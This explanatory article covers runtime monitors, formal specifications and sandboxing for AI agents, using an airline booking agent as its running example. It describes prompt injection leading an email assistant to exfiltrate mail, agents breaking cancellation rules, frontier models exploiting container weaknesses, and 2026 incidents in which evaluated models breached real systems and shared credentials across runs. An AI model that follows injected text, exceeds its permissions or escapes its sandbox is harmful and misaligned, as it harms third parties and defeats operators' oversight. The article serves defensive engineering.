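# Verifiable specifications for AI agents as a complement to sandboxed execution

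## What specifications and sandboxes each constrain

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. It acts through tools, which are programs or online services that search a database, send an email, run a command or cancel a booking. Many of these actions are hard to undo, and because the model chooses its own next step, the operator cannot list in advance everything it will do. Sandboxes and specifications can both limit an agent without relying on trust in the model. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits the files, network, processes and credentials a program can reach. A specification is a statement of allowed behaviour precise enough for a program to check, for instance that no refund exceeds the original payment.

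Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* gives a simple example of why an operator would want such limits. A user asks an email assistant, which has tools for fetching and sending mail, to summarize the inbox. One message contains text telling the assistant to send a summary to an outside address and not mention it, and the assistant does so. This is called prompt injection, where the model follows instructions in text that it should only read. Testing the model beforehand cannot rule this out. Meijer compares it to software testing, which can reveal faults but cannot prove that there are none.

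### The agent loop and the trace

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, break the agent's loop into five steps:

1. The runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model, sends the model a prompt and receives text back.
2. The runtime looks in that text for a tool call, meaning a request that names one tool and supplies its arguments.
3. A tool runner executes the call, which may change a database or a file system.
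4. The runtime appends the result to the prompt, and the model runs again.
5. When the model's output contains no tool call, the runtime passes the text to the user and the session ends.

The model only produces text, which other software turns into actions. An operator can add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each proposed tool call against the specification before the call runs.

A monitor usually needs to know what has already happened, and for that it keeps a trace, the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write it as

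σ = ⟨(a₁, x₁, r₁), …, (aₖ, xₖ, rₖ)⟩

where aᵢ is the tool, xᵢ its arguments and rᵢ the result that came back. Kamath and colleagues add to each entry a reading of the relevant tool state just before the call, such as whether an order belongs to the customer who is asking about it, because the calls and results alone do not always reveal this. The model's reasoning does not appear in the trace, and neither does anything that happens inside a tool while it runs.

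The operator can also impose a limit at the operating system level. A tool needs the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the system can block either one. Some agents have both limits. *From Translation to Superset* (2026) describes a production coding agent in which every tool call goes through a policy check and an approval step, and then runs inside a sandbox.

### An airline agent in a container

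Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test in which a model serves simulated customers of an airline. The agent has thirteen tools, six of which write to the booking database, and a policy document in plain English. The booking service enforces some of the policy itself. If the agent names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, it gets an error back. Other rules depend on the agent alone, and the policy includes a warning that the service does not check whether a cancellation is allowed. He and colleagues work with a later version of the same airline, from *τ²-Bench* (2025), and use two of its rules as an example:

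- **The flown-status rule.** Before cancelling a reservation, the agent must verify that the customer has not yet flown any of its flights.
- **The 24-hour rule.** The agent may cancel a reservation only if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours.

This simplifies the original policy, which also allows later cancellations if the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer bought insurance that covers their reason for cancelling.

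Suppose the airline runs this agent in a container, a common form of sandbox that gives a program its own restricted view of files and the network. The container can reach only the booking service over the network. A customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, which she booked 26 hours ago. The agent looks up the reservation, skips every other check and calls the cancellation tool.

At the operating-system level, this is a permitted program opening a connection to a permitted destination. An eligible cancellation would look the same, so the sandbox lets both through. The booking service does not check the rule either, so it carries out the cancellation. Checking the trace against the specification, however, shows that the call breaks both rules, because the agent cancelled RES123 without first checking its flown status and the booking was two hours too old. The call would break the flown-status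 rule even if the customer had flown nothing, because that rule requires the check itself.

The airline could tighten the sandbox by adding a network proxy that refuses cancellation requests, but this would block eligible cancellations too. To tell them apart, the proxy would need the booking time and a record of earlier calls, which would make it a runtime monitor in another location. The airline could also build the 24-hour rule into the booking service, which is probably the better place for it if the airline controls that service. The flown-status rule is harder to move there because it concerns the order of the agent's actions. Also, an agent's operator often does not own the services the agent calls.

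Violations of this kind are common when the policy is stated in the prompt but nothing enforces it. A study by He and colleagues tested four models this way on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 64%, but completed only 52% without breaking a rule. GPT-5.4-mini completed 48%, and 34% without breaking a rule. The container described above would not have prevented these violations, because they were calls to the airline's own tools.

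### A program the monitor cannot follow

The sandbox constrains an agent better than the specification does once the agent can run programs. Suppose the airline agent also has a tool that runs Python scripts, intended for calculating refunds. The agent could write a script that opens every file in the container, including an export of passenger records that somebody left there. The trace would record one call to the script tool, with the script and its output. The monitor could not refuse the individual file reads, because they happen inside the script and are not tool calls.

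*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor can't reliably judge the script from its text before it runs, because one shell command or Python script can carry out file and network operations that are difficult to predict without running it. A sandbox doesn't depend on predicting them. If the operator keeps the passenger records out of the container, no script in it can open them. The operating system can also apply finer limits. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a design that intercepts each system call, which is a program's request to the core of the operating system, and evaluates it before the system acts on it, so a denied operation never takes effect, even deep inside a single tool call.

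Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, set out what information is available at each of the two places, for four common actions:

| Action | At the tool call | At the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the argument | The path after the system has resolved it |
| Write a file | The path in the argument | The write permissions on the mounted directories |
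| Send a web request | The name of the service and the content of the request | The network destination |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The mounted directories and the network boundary |

The difference between a path and a resolved path matters because a harmless-looking file name can be an alias for a protected file. For web requests, the check at the tool call has the advantage because it has access to the content. Singh and Srinivasa note that a given policy does not necessarily use the information available to it.

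Specifications usually apply to tool calls and sandboxes to operating-system resources, but the system that Sistla and colleagues built checks system calls against a specification. In their example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a sensitive inventory file over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The specification allows the first upload but denies the second because of the copy that came before it. A fixed list of allowed destinations would either allow both uploads or deny both.

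### Safety and liveness

Both airline rules forbid the agent from cancelling unless some condition holds. This makes them safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a trace violates a safety property, some finite beginning of that trace already violates it, and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair the violation. For RES123, that beginning ends with the cancellation call, so a monitor that has the trace so far and the proposed call can block the call before it runs.

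A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. No finite trace can definitively violate it, because the agent might still take the required action. He and colleagues give an example from a set of file-handling tasks, in which an agent that has written a file must later read it back to confirm the result. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has a similar rule for a calendar agent, which must email every attendee whenever it changes an event. The emails must follow directly, which is stricter than "eventually". A monitor can block a bad call, but blocking does not make the model send an email. He and colleagues observed this limit in NeMo Guardrails, a tool that has a second language model judge each action. It could stop a write that lacked an earlier read, but it could not ensure that the agent read the file afterwards.

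These duties are easier to check than the pure definition would imply, because real sessions end, which makes "before the session ends" a deadline. In the design of Kamath and colleagues, the runtime tests whether the trace may stop where it is and records an error if it may not. This detects the omission only after the write has happened. To rule out the omission in advance, a program has to examine what the agent intends to do next, which requires the agent to have a plan.

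An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule of the form "never do X", because its empty trace contains no violation. Conformance, the share of tasks in which an agent never violates the specification, therefore means little without the share of tasks it completed. In He and colleagues' retail tests with the model Gemini 3 Flash, the unguarded agent and three guardrail systems all conformed on more than 90% of tasks, but none completed more than 42.1%. Sandboxes have the same weakness. A container with no files and no network is very secure, but the airline could not use it to serve customers.

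### Complete mediation and the trusted base

Both kinds of limit are much older than language models. In "A Note on the Confinement Problem" (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from passing on the data its user entrusts to it. He warned that a program can leak data through channels not meant for communication, for instance by varying how heavily it loads the machine. In a 1972 computer security study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, which checks every access a program attempts against a set of authorizations. Sandboxing for agents addresses Lampson's problem, and the work on monitors cites Anderson directly. *Causality Laundering* (2026) applies the classical requirements to tool calls: every call must go through the monitor, the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor, and people must be able to analyse and test how the monitor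 behaves.

Complete mediation means that every effect the agent can have passes through the check. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* meets this condition by being the only connection between the model's software and the tools, as long as the operator installs it that way. The airline's container fails the condition because its network route leads straight to the booking service. If a script finds the credential that the cancellation tool uses, it can send the cancellation itself. The sandbox permits the connection, and the monitor has no cancellation call to check. The operator can fix this by keeping the credential outside the container and making the container's only network route lead to the monitor. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system built this way, in which the agent runs inside a sandbox and can reach the world only through a fixed set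 of tools, each behind a check. The sandbox's own restrictions must also be complete. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that they no longer are once a component can reach an unrestricted shell or an unfiltered channel.

The trusted base is the software, formal descriptions of the tools, and assumptions that must be right for a guarantee to hold. Both methods are meant to keep the language model out of it, but it can still be large. Sistla and colleagues list the host's operating system kernel, the layer that traces system calls, the temporary file system's driver, the network proxy, their own program for inferring what a command did, and the checker, compiler and runtime of Lean, the language in which they write and prove their policies. Ciliberto and colleagues name a small proof checker, the open software of their sandbox, and the descriptions of the tools.

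An operator has to trust some components that are not security software, such as the data sources an agent's tools read. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a monitor for tool calls, gives the example of a compromised directory that returns a wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up addresses. Similarly, if the airline agent's flown-status tool reads yesterday's data, the agent can obey both rules and still cancel a trip that the customer has begun. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. Evaluating a claim that a sandbox, a monitor or a proof makes an agent safe therefore requires knowing exactly what the method guarantees, under which assumptions, how much it costs, how much delay it adds and how many tasks it leaves unfinished.

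## How a sandbox confines an agent

An operator usually builds a sandbox from several mechanisms, each enforced by its own component. Some restrict a single process and any processes it starts. Others give the agent a separate view of the machine or its own operating system, filter outgoing network traffic, or withhold passwords and access tokens. None of them refers to the agent's task, but an operator can still specify what they enforce as precisely as a rule about cancellations. One published sandbox comes with such a specification.

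### Restricting a process and its files

A program needs a system call for every file access and network connection, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, can refuse it. Linux has several ways to restrict a process further. A namespace gives a process its own copy of some part of the system, such as the list of network interfaces, so a process in a new, unconnected network namespace has no route to the outside. A system-call filter rejects calls based on their number and raw arguments. It cannot look up the file name that an argument points to, so it cannot allow access to one directory and block another. Landlock, a newer part of the kernel, can restrict access by directory. A process gives the kernel a list of paths and the rights it wants to keep on each, and from then on the kernel enforces those limits on the process and all its descendants.

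Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, combine namespaces and Landlock in a sandbox for training a model to work at the command line. The model writes a shell command, the sandbox runs it, and the resulting files and output determine the reward. The specification covers P, the process that runs the command together with all its descendants. With W for the task's working directory, R for a fixed set of system paths and T for a time limit, it has four conditions:

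writes(P) ⊆ W

reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R

net(P) = ∅

wall(P) ≤ T

P may write only inside W, read only inside W and R, and use no network. It must finish within T, which was ten seconds in the experiments. Landlock enforces the read and write limits, and an empty network namespace blocks network access. A watchdog, which is an ordinary program in the parent process, enforces the time limit by killing the whole session when time runs out. For the guarantee to hold, the kernel must enforce its restrictions correctly, the launcher must install them before the command starts, and the watchdog must find every process it has to kill. The guarantee does not depend on the model or on what the command was meant to do.

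### Why it covers programs nobody has analysed

The conditions hold because the kernel checks every system call before acting on it. If every write that the kernel permits lands in W, then any sequence of permitted writes stays in W, regardless of its length or how the program arrived at it. Child processes inherit the same restrictions, so a program can't escape them by starting another one. This argument doesn't depend on the program's text, so it applies equally to a one-line command, a downloaded binary and a script that the model just wrote.

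A monitor that has only a script's text cannot always determine which files the script will touch, because computability theory rules out a general procedure for doing so.

Su and Wen's sandbox also contains a check that no such argument supports. Before a command runs, a filter rejects it if its text matches a pattern for recursive deletion or for a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stalls. The filter exists because the four conditions permit both. Deleting everything in W is a write inside W, and no condition limits the number of processes. But a program can delete files in many ways, and a list of patterns covers only the ones its author thought of. Rashidi's survey (2026), *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile,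 depending on the class of bypass. A fifth condition that caps the number of processes would be a better remedy, at least for the fork bomb, and Linux can enforce such a cap in the kernel.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container combines several namespaces with its own filesystem and usually a system-call filter. A program called the container runtime sets these up, and the host's kernel enforces them. Because every container on a machine shares that kernel, the operator has to trust the kernel, the runtime and the configuration given to the runtime. Rashidi confirmed in the US government's vulnerability database that runc, a common runtime, had a since-patched flaw that let a crafted container reach the host's files. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark on which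 frontier models could find and exploit known weaknesses that testers had placed in containers.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls its access to the real hardware. An agent that gains full control of the inner kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Isolation therefore depends on the hypervisor and the processor rather than on the host's large system-call interface. Firecracker is a hypervisor for small virtual machines, or microVMs, that start quickly. gVisor is an intermediate option, with a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and answers the agent's system calls itself. Marchand and colleagues report that large inference providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and local developer tooling uses ordinary Docker containers for speed and compatibility. An operator may also want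 proof that the kernel enforcing the confinement is correct.

Sandboxing assumes that the processor can be trusted. Modern processors execute instructions speculatively, before they have established whether the program needs them, and the discarded work can leave measurable traces. These traces are a modern example of what worried Lampson, channels that nobody intended for communication. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) describes a sandbox as a policy that marks all memory outside it as secret, and distinguishes two properties. A program is "vanilla-sandboxed" if it never accesses memory outside the bounds. It is "generally sandboxed" if nothing outside the bounds affects what an attacker can observe, even one who probes the processor's internal state. The second property is stronger, and the paper proves that the first implies it only with a further condition on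 what speculation can reveal, and only on processors that satisfy a stated contract.

### Network allowlists and credentials

The airline agent needs the booking service, so it cannot run under net(P) = ∅. The operator can replace that condition with net(P) ⊆ A, where A is a list of permitted destinations. A proxy usually enforces this condition by checking each outgoing request against the list, and the sandbox must block any traffic that bypasses the proxy.

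GitLab, a platform for hosting software projects, runs its agents' automated jobs, which it calls flows, this way. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a design built on Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, in which a flow can by default reach only the machine it runs on, the customer's GitLab site and GitLab's own workflow service. Administrators can add domains and decide whether project owners may add more. The trusted base then includes the proxy, everyone who can edit the list of allowed domains, and every service on that list.

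The last layer concerns credentials, the keys and tokens that prove to a service who is calling. As with the airline's cancellation tool, the operator can keep the key outside the sandbox, with a tool or proxy that attaches it to permitted requests. The tool or proxy controls when the agent's requests carry the key, and the service determines what the key allows. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recommends issuing separate credentials for each run, with narrow permissions and early expiry, so that a leaked credential is of little use and investigators can tell which run used it.

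It's easy to put a credential on the wrong side of the sandbox boundary by accident. GitLab lets a project define a setup script for its flows, and this script runs outside the sandbox with the access tokens of the user who started the flow in its environment. GitLab warns that anyone who can edit the project's configuration file can therefore influence what runs under another user's identity. A coding agent running without isolation on a developer's own machine has access to far more. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, it can access any file that a shell command can, make network requests from the workstation, and read every environment variable in the session except three named tokens. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* states that security in such modes depends mainly on human approval.

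### What isolation costs

The measured overhead depends on what the designers isolate. *IsolateGPT* (2024) runs each of an assistant's apps in its own space with its own language model, and a central hub passes messages between them with the user's permission. The prototype used GPT-4, so its absolute times are out of date, but the comparison with an otherwise similar system without isolation is still useful. Queries that needed one app took 39.2 seconds on average, compared with 32.0 without isolation, and queries that needed several apps took 65.3 seconds, compared with 30.3. The slowdown stayed within about 30% for three-quarters of all queries, and on a sample of queries the model cost 1.85 times as much.

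Nearly all of the extra time on multi-app queries went into planning and retrieving memory, in the hub and in the separate app spaces. The delay therefore came from extra language-model steps, and the operating system's checks added little. Isolation did not change task accuracy on the app benchmarks. Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the system without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission dialogue, always with a warning, and their success depended on the user's answer.

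Another cost arises when an agent tries several approaches and needs to go back. Files that it changed stay changed unless the sandbox can restore an earlier state. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured this for coding agents that search through many possible repairs to a program. Existing systems save and restore an entire virtual machine, although a single step changed on average only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox saves only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files and puts a new writable layer on top, and it keeps a frozen copy of the process from which it can start again. The comparison covered two other agent sandboxes, E2B and CubeSandbox, which the researchers ran on their own hardware:

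| System | Save state (mean) | Restore state (mean) | Total run time, relative to model and actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms | 1.64 to 1.86 times |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | 1.74 to 2.04 times |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1.01 to 1.02 times |

DeltaBox saves its state while the model is generating its next action, so the agent does not have to wait for the save. These figures measure the overhead of saving and restoring state, and are little help in estimating the overhead of confinement. DeltaBox also isolates attempts less than E2B and CubeSandbox do. Those two restore a whole virtual machine for each attempt, while DeltaBox keeps all attempts at one task inside the same virtual machine, where they share a kernel. Sharing a kernel is probably acceptable when the attempts belong to one user and one task. Restoring a sandbox does not undo the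 agent's actions outside it. If the airline agent has cancelled a booking, returning its container to an earlier state will not bring the booking back.

### What an allowed service adds

The RES123 cancellation was a forbidden request to a permitted destination. Raftari describes the same difficulty in security testing, where an agent may attack a simulated target but must leave real systems alone. An attack on a real system can consist of the same operations as an attack on the simulated one. An agent may be able to reach a system that it has no permission to use, and written permissions restrain a process only after somebody translates them into routes, identities and access rights.

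The condition net(P) ⊆ A limits where the agent can send requests directly, but not what the receiving services do afterwards. A service on the allowlist might fetch a page from elsewhere, store a file that outsiders can download, or start a job on another machine. InfoQ (2026) makes this point about coding agents, whose sandboxes often permit package registries, source-control systems and internal development services, which an attacker or the agent itself can try to exploit. So the agent can do whatever the services in A can be made to do with the access it has, and an operator cannot tell what that includes from the allowlist.

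GitLab offers an optional list of recommended domains that includes GitHub, the main package registries and any address under Amazon's S3 storage service. A build may well need all of these, but S3 also hosts data for many unrelated customers, and a domain filter does not separate a company's own storage from a stranger's. GitLab leaves the option off by default and warns that an agent could use these domains to send data out.

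### When the protection is missing

A sandbox enforces its restrictions only if it is running. To sandbox a flow, GitLab needs the Sandbox Runtime in the container image, and the job needs permission to create the namespaces that the runtime uses. If either is missing, GitLab by default runs the flow without the sandbox and prints a warning in the job's log. The network policy then has no effect, and the flow can contact anything that the host machine can reach. An administrator's allowlist could therefore apply to none of the flows in a project that uses its own image. The flows would still complete their tasks, so the warning in the log would be the only sign of the problem.

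GitLab says this default keeps flows running where sandboxing is unavailable. It now also has a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes such jobs fail, and project owners cannot switch it off in their configuration files. However, the setting checks whether a command named `srt` is available, and a project with a custom image or a setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab states that the setting cannot guarantee isolation for those projects. For jobs that run unsandboxed, it recommends restricting the network from outside the job with a host firewall or a cluster network policy, which does not depend on anything the project installs.

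Few studies have examined errors by the people who configure these systems. Every mechanism that Rashidi reviewed assumes an honest policy author, and none addresses mistakes in writing the policy.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In 2026, three AI companies acknowledged that models under cybersecurity evaluation had reached real systems outside the test. Raftari compares these incidents, relying mostly on the companies' reports and statements, and finds two different kinds of failure, though news coverage tended to call them all escapes.

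OpenAI's isolation failed in July, according to Raftari's summary of the company's technical report. Agents working on difficult evaluations got past the intended boundary and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. A team inside OpenAI had noticed disallowed internet access in May, and monitoring had detected suspicious network scanning on June 27, but the evaluation continued. The operators had treated each run as separate, but agents in different runs exchanged techniques and credentials through a shared package service that they could write to.

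Anthropic reported in July that its incidents began when a third-party test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the prompt described an offline simulation. Models compromised real systems while pursuing the simulated task, but one internal model stopped once it recognized that its target was real. The resource specification net(P) = ∅ appeared only in the prompt, as a sentence, and no component enforced it. The first review covered 141,006 evaluation sessions but missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic found when it examined sessions that the review had left out.

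Google's case appears to be of the same kind. The company confirmed to reporters that Gemini had accessed systems of three real organizations in May, while the evaluation firm Irregular was testing it in an environment with unintended internet access. Google said the model stopped in all three instances, though it had already gained access. Google had published no technical report that Raftari could use, so he treats the details as provisional.

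The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Where isolation failed, the software enforcing it had weaknesses, and Raftari recommends testing that software against agents that try to escape. Where the network was open by mistake, the operator could have found the error by trying to connect to the outside from within the environment. Raftari recommends running such tests before and during every run. He also wants a separate layer that denies out-of-scope actions even when the isolation is misconfigured.

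Raftari also proposes a numerical score, which he has not tested experimentally. Each layer i receives a value bᵢ between 0 and 1 for how well it is assured. The whole system gets either the lowest value, min bᵢ, or the product of the values if the layers fail independently. Oddly, adding a layer can never raise the score under either formula. If the values are probabilities and either of two layers would stop a given action alone, the relevant quantity is the chance that at least one holds, 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂). For two independent layers at 0.9, that chance is 0.99, whereas the product is 0.81. Raftari's warning about shared dependencies applies to this figure too. GitLab's file and network restrictions both come from the same runtime, so when it is missing, both disappear and only something like the firewall outside the job still limits the agent.

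## How rules are turned into checkable specifications

A specification can take several forms, which differ in how much of the agent's behaviour a rule can refer to.

### From example tests to information-flow rules

The table writes the airline's flown-status rule in each form, roughly from the weakest to the strongest, with r for the reservation number.

| Form | The flown-status rule in that form |
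|---|---|
| Example test | The customer has flown one flight of RES123 and asks to cancel; the booking must stay unchanged |
| Property-based test | Over many randomly generated bookings, the agent never cancels one with a flown flight |
| Type | The cancellation tool accepts r only together with a value of type NotFlown(r) |
| Tool contract | Before the call, the customer has flown no flight of r; after it, the status of r is "cancelled" |
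| Rule over a single call | Not possible, because the arguments of a cancellation do not show what happened earlier |
| Formula over the trace | A check on r that returned true comes before any cancellation of r |
| Information-flow rule | The answer "not flown" comes from the flown-status tool and not from the customer's message |

Tests only sample the agent's behaviour and do not block any of its actions after deployment. They can also have gaps that are easy to miss. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on software development, illustrates property-based testing with a sorting function. The test generates random lists and checks that no element of the output is larger than the next one, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

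Types can rule out a mistake before a program runs. A refinement type attaches a condition to a value, such as being greater than zero. A dependent type can refer to other values, so a matrix multiplication can accept only matrices with compatible dimensions. If cancelling r requires a value of type NotFlown(r), and only the flown-status tool can issue one, a program that cancels r without that value does not compile. This suits an agent that writes whole programs in such a language, but an agent that sends one call at a time has nothing to compile, so the runtime would have to check the value at each call.

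A tool contract states what must be true before a call (the precondition) and what holds afterwards (the postcondition). He and colleagues define preconditions over a call's inputs alone. This would exclude the contract in the table, whose precondition would have to refer to the booking database because a reservation number does not show whether a flight has departed. An agent that cancels an unflown booking without checking whether it has been flown would satisfy the table's contract but break the flown-status rule.

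Information-flow rules restrict where data may come from or go. In an example from He and colleagues, the amount of a refund must depend on the result of looking up the same reservation. This prevents the agent from inventing a figure but does not check the arithmetic, so a refund calculated as ten times the fare would also pass. Enforcing such a rule means tracking the origin of every value. This is difficult with a language model, Doshi and colleagues point out, because tool results usually go into the model's context, where each can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

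### The flown-status rule as a formula

He and colleagues write their rules in first-order logic, which can make statements about all calls in a trace or about the existence of one. The flown-status rule takes five steps to build:

1. The rule applies to every cancellation, so the formula begins with ∀c : Cancel, "for every call c to the cancellation tool".
2. Each cancellation needs a check: ∃c′ : NoFlown, "there is a call c′ to the flown-status tool". This tool returns true if the customer has flown nothing.
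3. The check must come earlier in the trace: c′ ≺ c.
4. Both calls must name the same reservation: c′.rid = c.rid, where rid is the reservation number among a call's arguments.
5. The check must have returned true: c′.r = true, where r is the call's result.

With ∧ for "and", the whole formula is

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true

A program can evaluate the formula by searching the entries before each cancellation in the trace for a suitable check. If ∃c′ came before ∀, the formula would require a single check that matches every cancellation in the trace, so the agent could never cancel two different reservations.

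Many systems use temporal logic instead. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found it in 13 of them, more than any other formal basis. For a single reservation, the rule in linear temporal logic is

¬cancel W checked

where ¬ means "not", "checked" stands for a check that returned true, and W ("weak until") means that no cancellation happens before such a check, or ever, if no such check happens. The basic logic has no variables for reservation numbers, so the author would need a copy of the formula for each reservation or an extended logic.

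The first-order formula does not limit how old the check can be, and it assumes that the tool's answer was correct. It covers only cancellations made through this tool. It does not require the agent to cancel an eligible booking or to explain a refusal. The 24-hour rule needs a separate formula.

In their airline tests, He and colleagues used a longer version because the checking tool there takes flights rather than a reservation number. This version also requires the agent to look up the reservation first and to pass the flights from that result to the check. A change to a tool's arguments can therefore require a new formula even if the policy stays the same.

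### From hazards to rules

The airline already had a written policy to translate. For an agent without one, Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method, used in fields such as aviation, that looks for hazards in the interactions between components. Their example is the calendar agent, which resolves scheduling conflicts and emails the people affected. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though no tool has malfunctioned and no attacker is involved.

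The method starts with the people the agent affects, here the user and the other attendees. The developer lists what each values and turns each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could suffer a leak, while attendees value timely news and could hear of a change too late. The developer then works out which agent behaviour could cause each loss, decides which losses are serious enough to address, and writes a requirement for each of those. For privacy, notification emails must contain only essential event details and no private information, such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user authorizes it.

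A program cannot check that requirement, because it has no test for "private" or "essential". The symbolic rule replaces these words with conditions a program can test. The details of an event are private to everyone who does not attend it, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private to its recipient. Similarly, the requirement to notify attendees "promptly" becomes a rule that the emails directly follow the update. Both replacements involve a judgment about what the words mean, so somebody who knows what the users want should probably make them.

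Doshi and colleagues then assign the rules to four tiers of enforcement:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Deny automatically | Private data flowing into an email |
| Mustlist | Require | One email to each attendee after an update |
| Allowlist | Permit without asking the user | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | Ask the user | Whether an email should include private information |

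The confirmation tier is meant to be small because people who receive too many approval requests start to grant them out of habit. The design therefore requires confirmation only when a decision could lead to an actual loss.

These rules also need data labels that a program can read. Most agents get descriptions of their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format whose safety annotations are optional and minimal. Doshi and colleagues propose making three labels compulsory: what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A label may also be "unsure", which can trigger a request for confirmation. Wrong labels would defeat the rules, so whoever supplies them must be trusted. That trust is reasonable for a company's own tools but much less so for tools from an open market.

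### How accurately models translate rules

Translating dozens of rules by hand is slow, so developers increasingly have a language model do it, a process called autoformalization. Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck, citing a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were semantically correct.

The *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can turn English descriptions of toy problems into problem files in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In these problems, a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles. A problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that should hold at the end, and a separate planning program then looks for the steps in between. Many different files can describe the same problem, so the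 researchers wrote a program to test whether two files are equivalent. It turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether renaming the objects can make the two graphs match.

Of the files GPT-4o produced, a parser could read 96.1% and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Roughly 70% therefore looked usable but described the wrong problem. The survey's range combines this result, from a leading model without special training, with the 34.2% achieved by the best specially trained model, Gemma 2 27B, an open model trained on the benchmark's own examples.

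In a significant portion of the errors, the models added object types that the definitions in the prompt did not include, probably because they had learned other versions of the same problems in training. Accuracy rose considerably when the scoring ignored types. Automatically comparing the output with the supplied definitions would probably catch this mistake.

These figures are a poor guide to how well a current model would translate the airline's policy, because the models date from 2024 and the descriptions contain a situation and a goal but no rules about what an agent may do. The gap between well-formed and correct output is more likely to remain with a current model. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report that over 90% of translations were well formed, but no study had a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. They give seven of their nine principal claims the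 lowest grade of certainty.

An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, use a model to translate policy documents into SMT-LIB, a common input language for solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Each formal rule comes with an English version, so a policy owner who does not read logic can still review it. Amazon sells this approach as Automated Reasoning checks in its Bedrock service. *VERAFI* (2025) applies it to financial rules, but puts the formal rules and their English versions into the agent's prompt as guidance. It does not validate the output against them, so they have no more force than any other instruction to the model.

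*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes a newer method that trains a smaller open model on a frontier model's translations. The method groups logically equivalent translations and uses the spread across groups to select the training data. The paper claims substantially better accuracy than prompting a frontier model, at a fifth to a twentieth of the cost.

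Most operators have no reference translation to compare a formalized rule with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) proposes a check that does not need one. A model formalizes a statement, translates the result back into English, and formalizes that English again. A formal tool then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, the method locates the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. The paper applies the method to two Texas legal codes, on transportation and on parks and wildlife.

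Checking whether translations agree is good at exposing random errors but much less effective against a consistent misreading. If a model always interprets "booked within the last 24 hours" as "departing within the next 24 hours", its translations will agree even though they are all wrong.

### The work of writing a specification

He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, then corrected the draft by hand and added formulas for cases it had missed. This took a few hours for each of their three domains, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. They ended up with 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for a retailer and 41 for 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and computer administration work. Each set of formulas applies to every task in its domain.

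That is little work compared with specifying a whole program. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. The airline formulas avoid this problem because they are partial. They restrict bookings, changes, cancellations, compensation and transfers to human staff, but do not define good customer service.

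The specification written in those few hours still contained errors. While auditing their experimental results, He and colleagues found and fixed rules that they had encoded wrongly or left out. They were careful readers with experience in formal methods, but they overlooked these errors until they examined what agents did. An operator should therefore plan a trial period in which somebody reads traces. The study's conformance scores count violations of these same formulas, so any remaining mistake affects the scores of every system in the comparison.

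### Testing a specification

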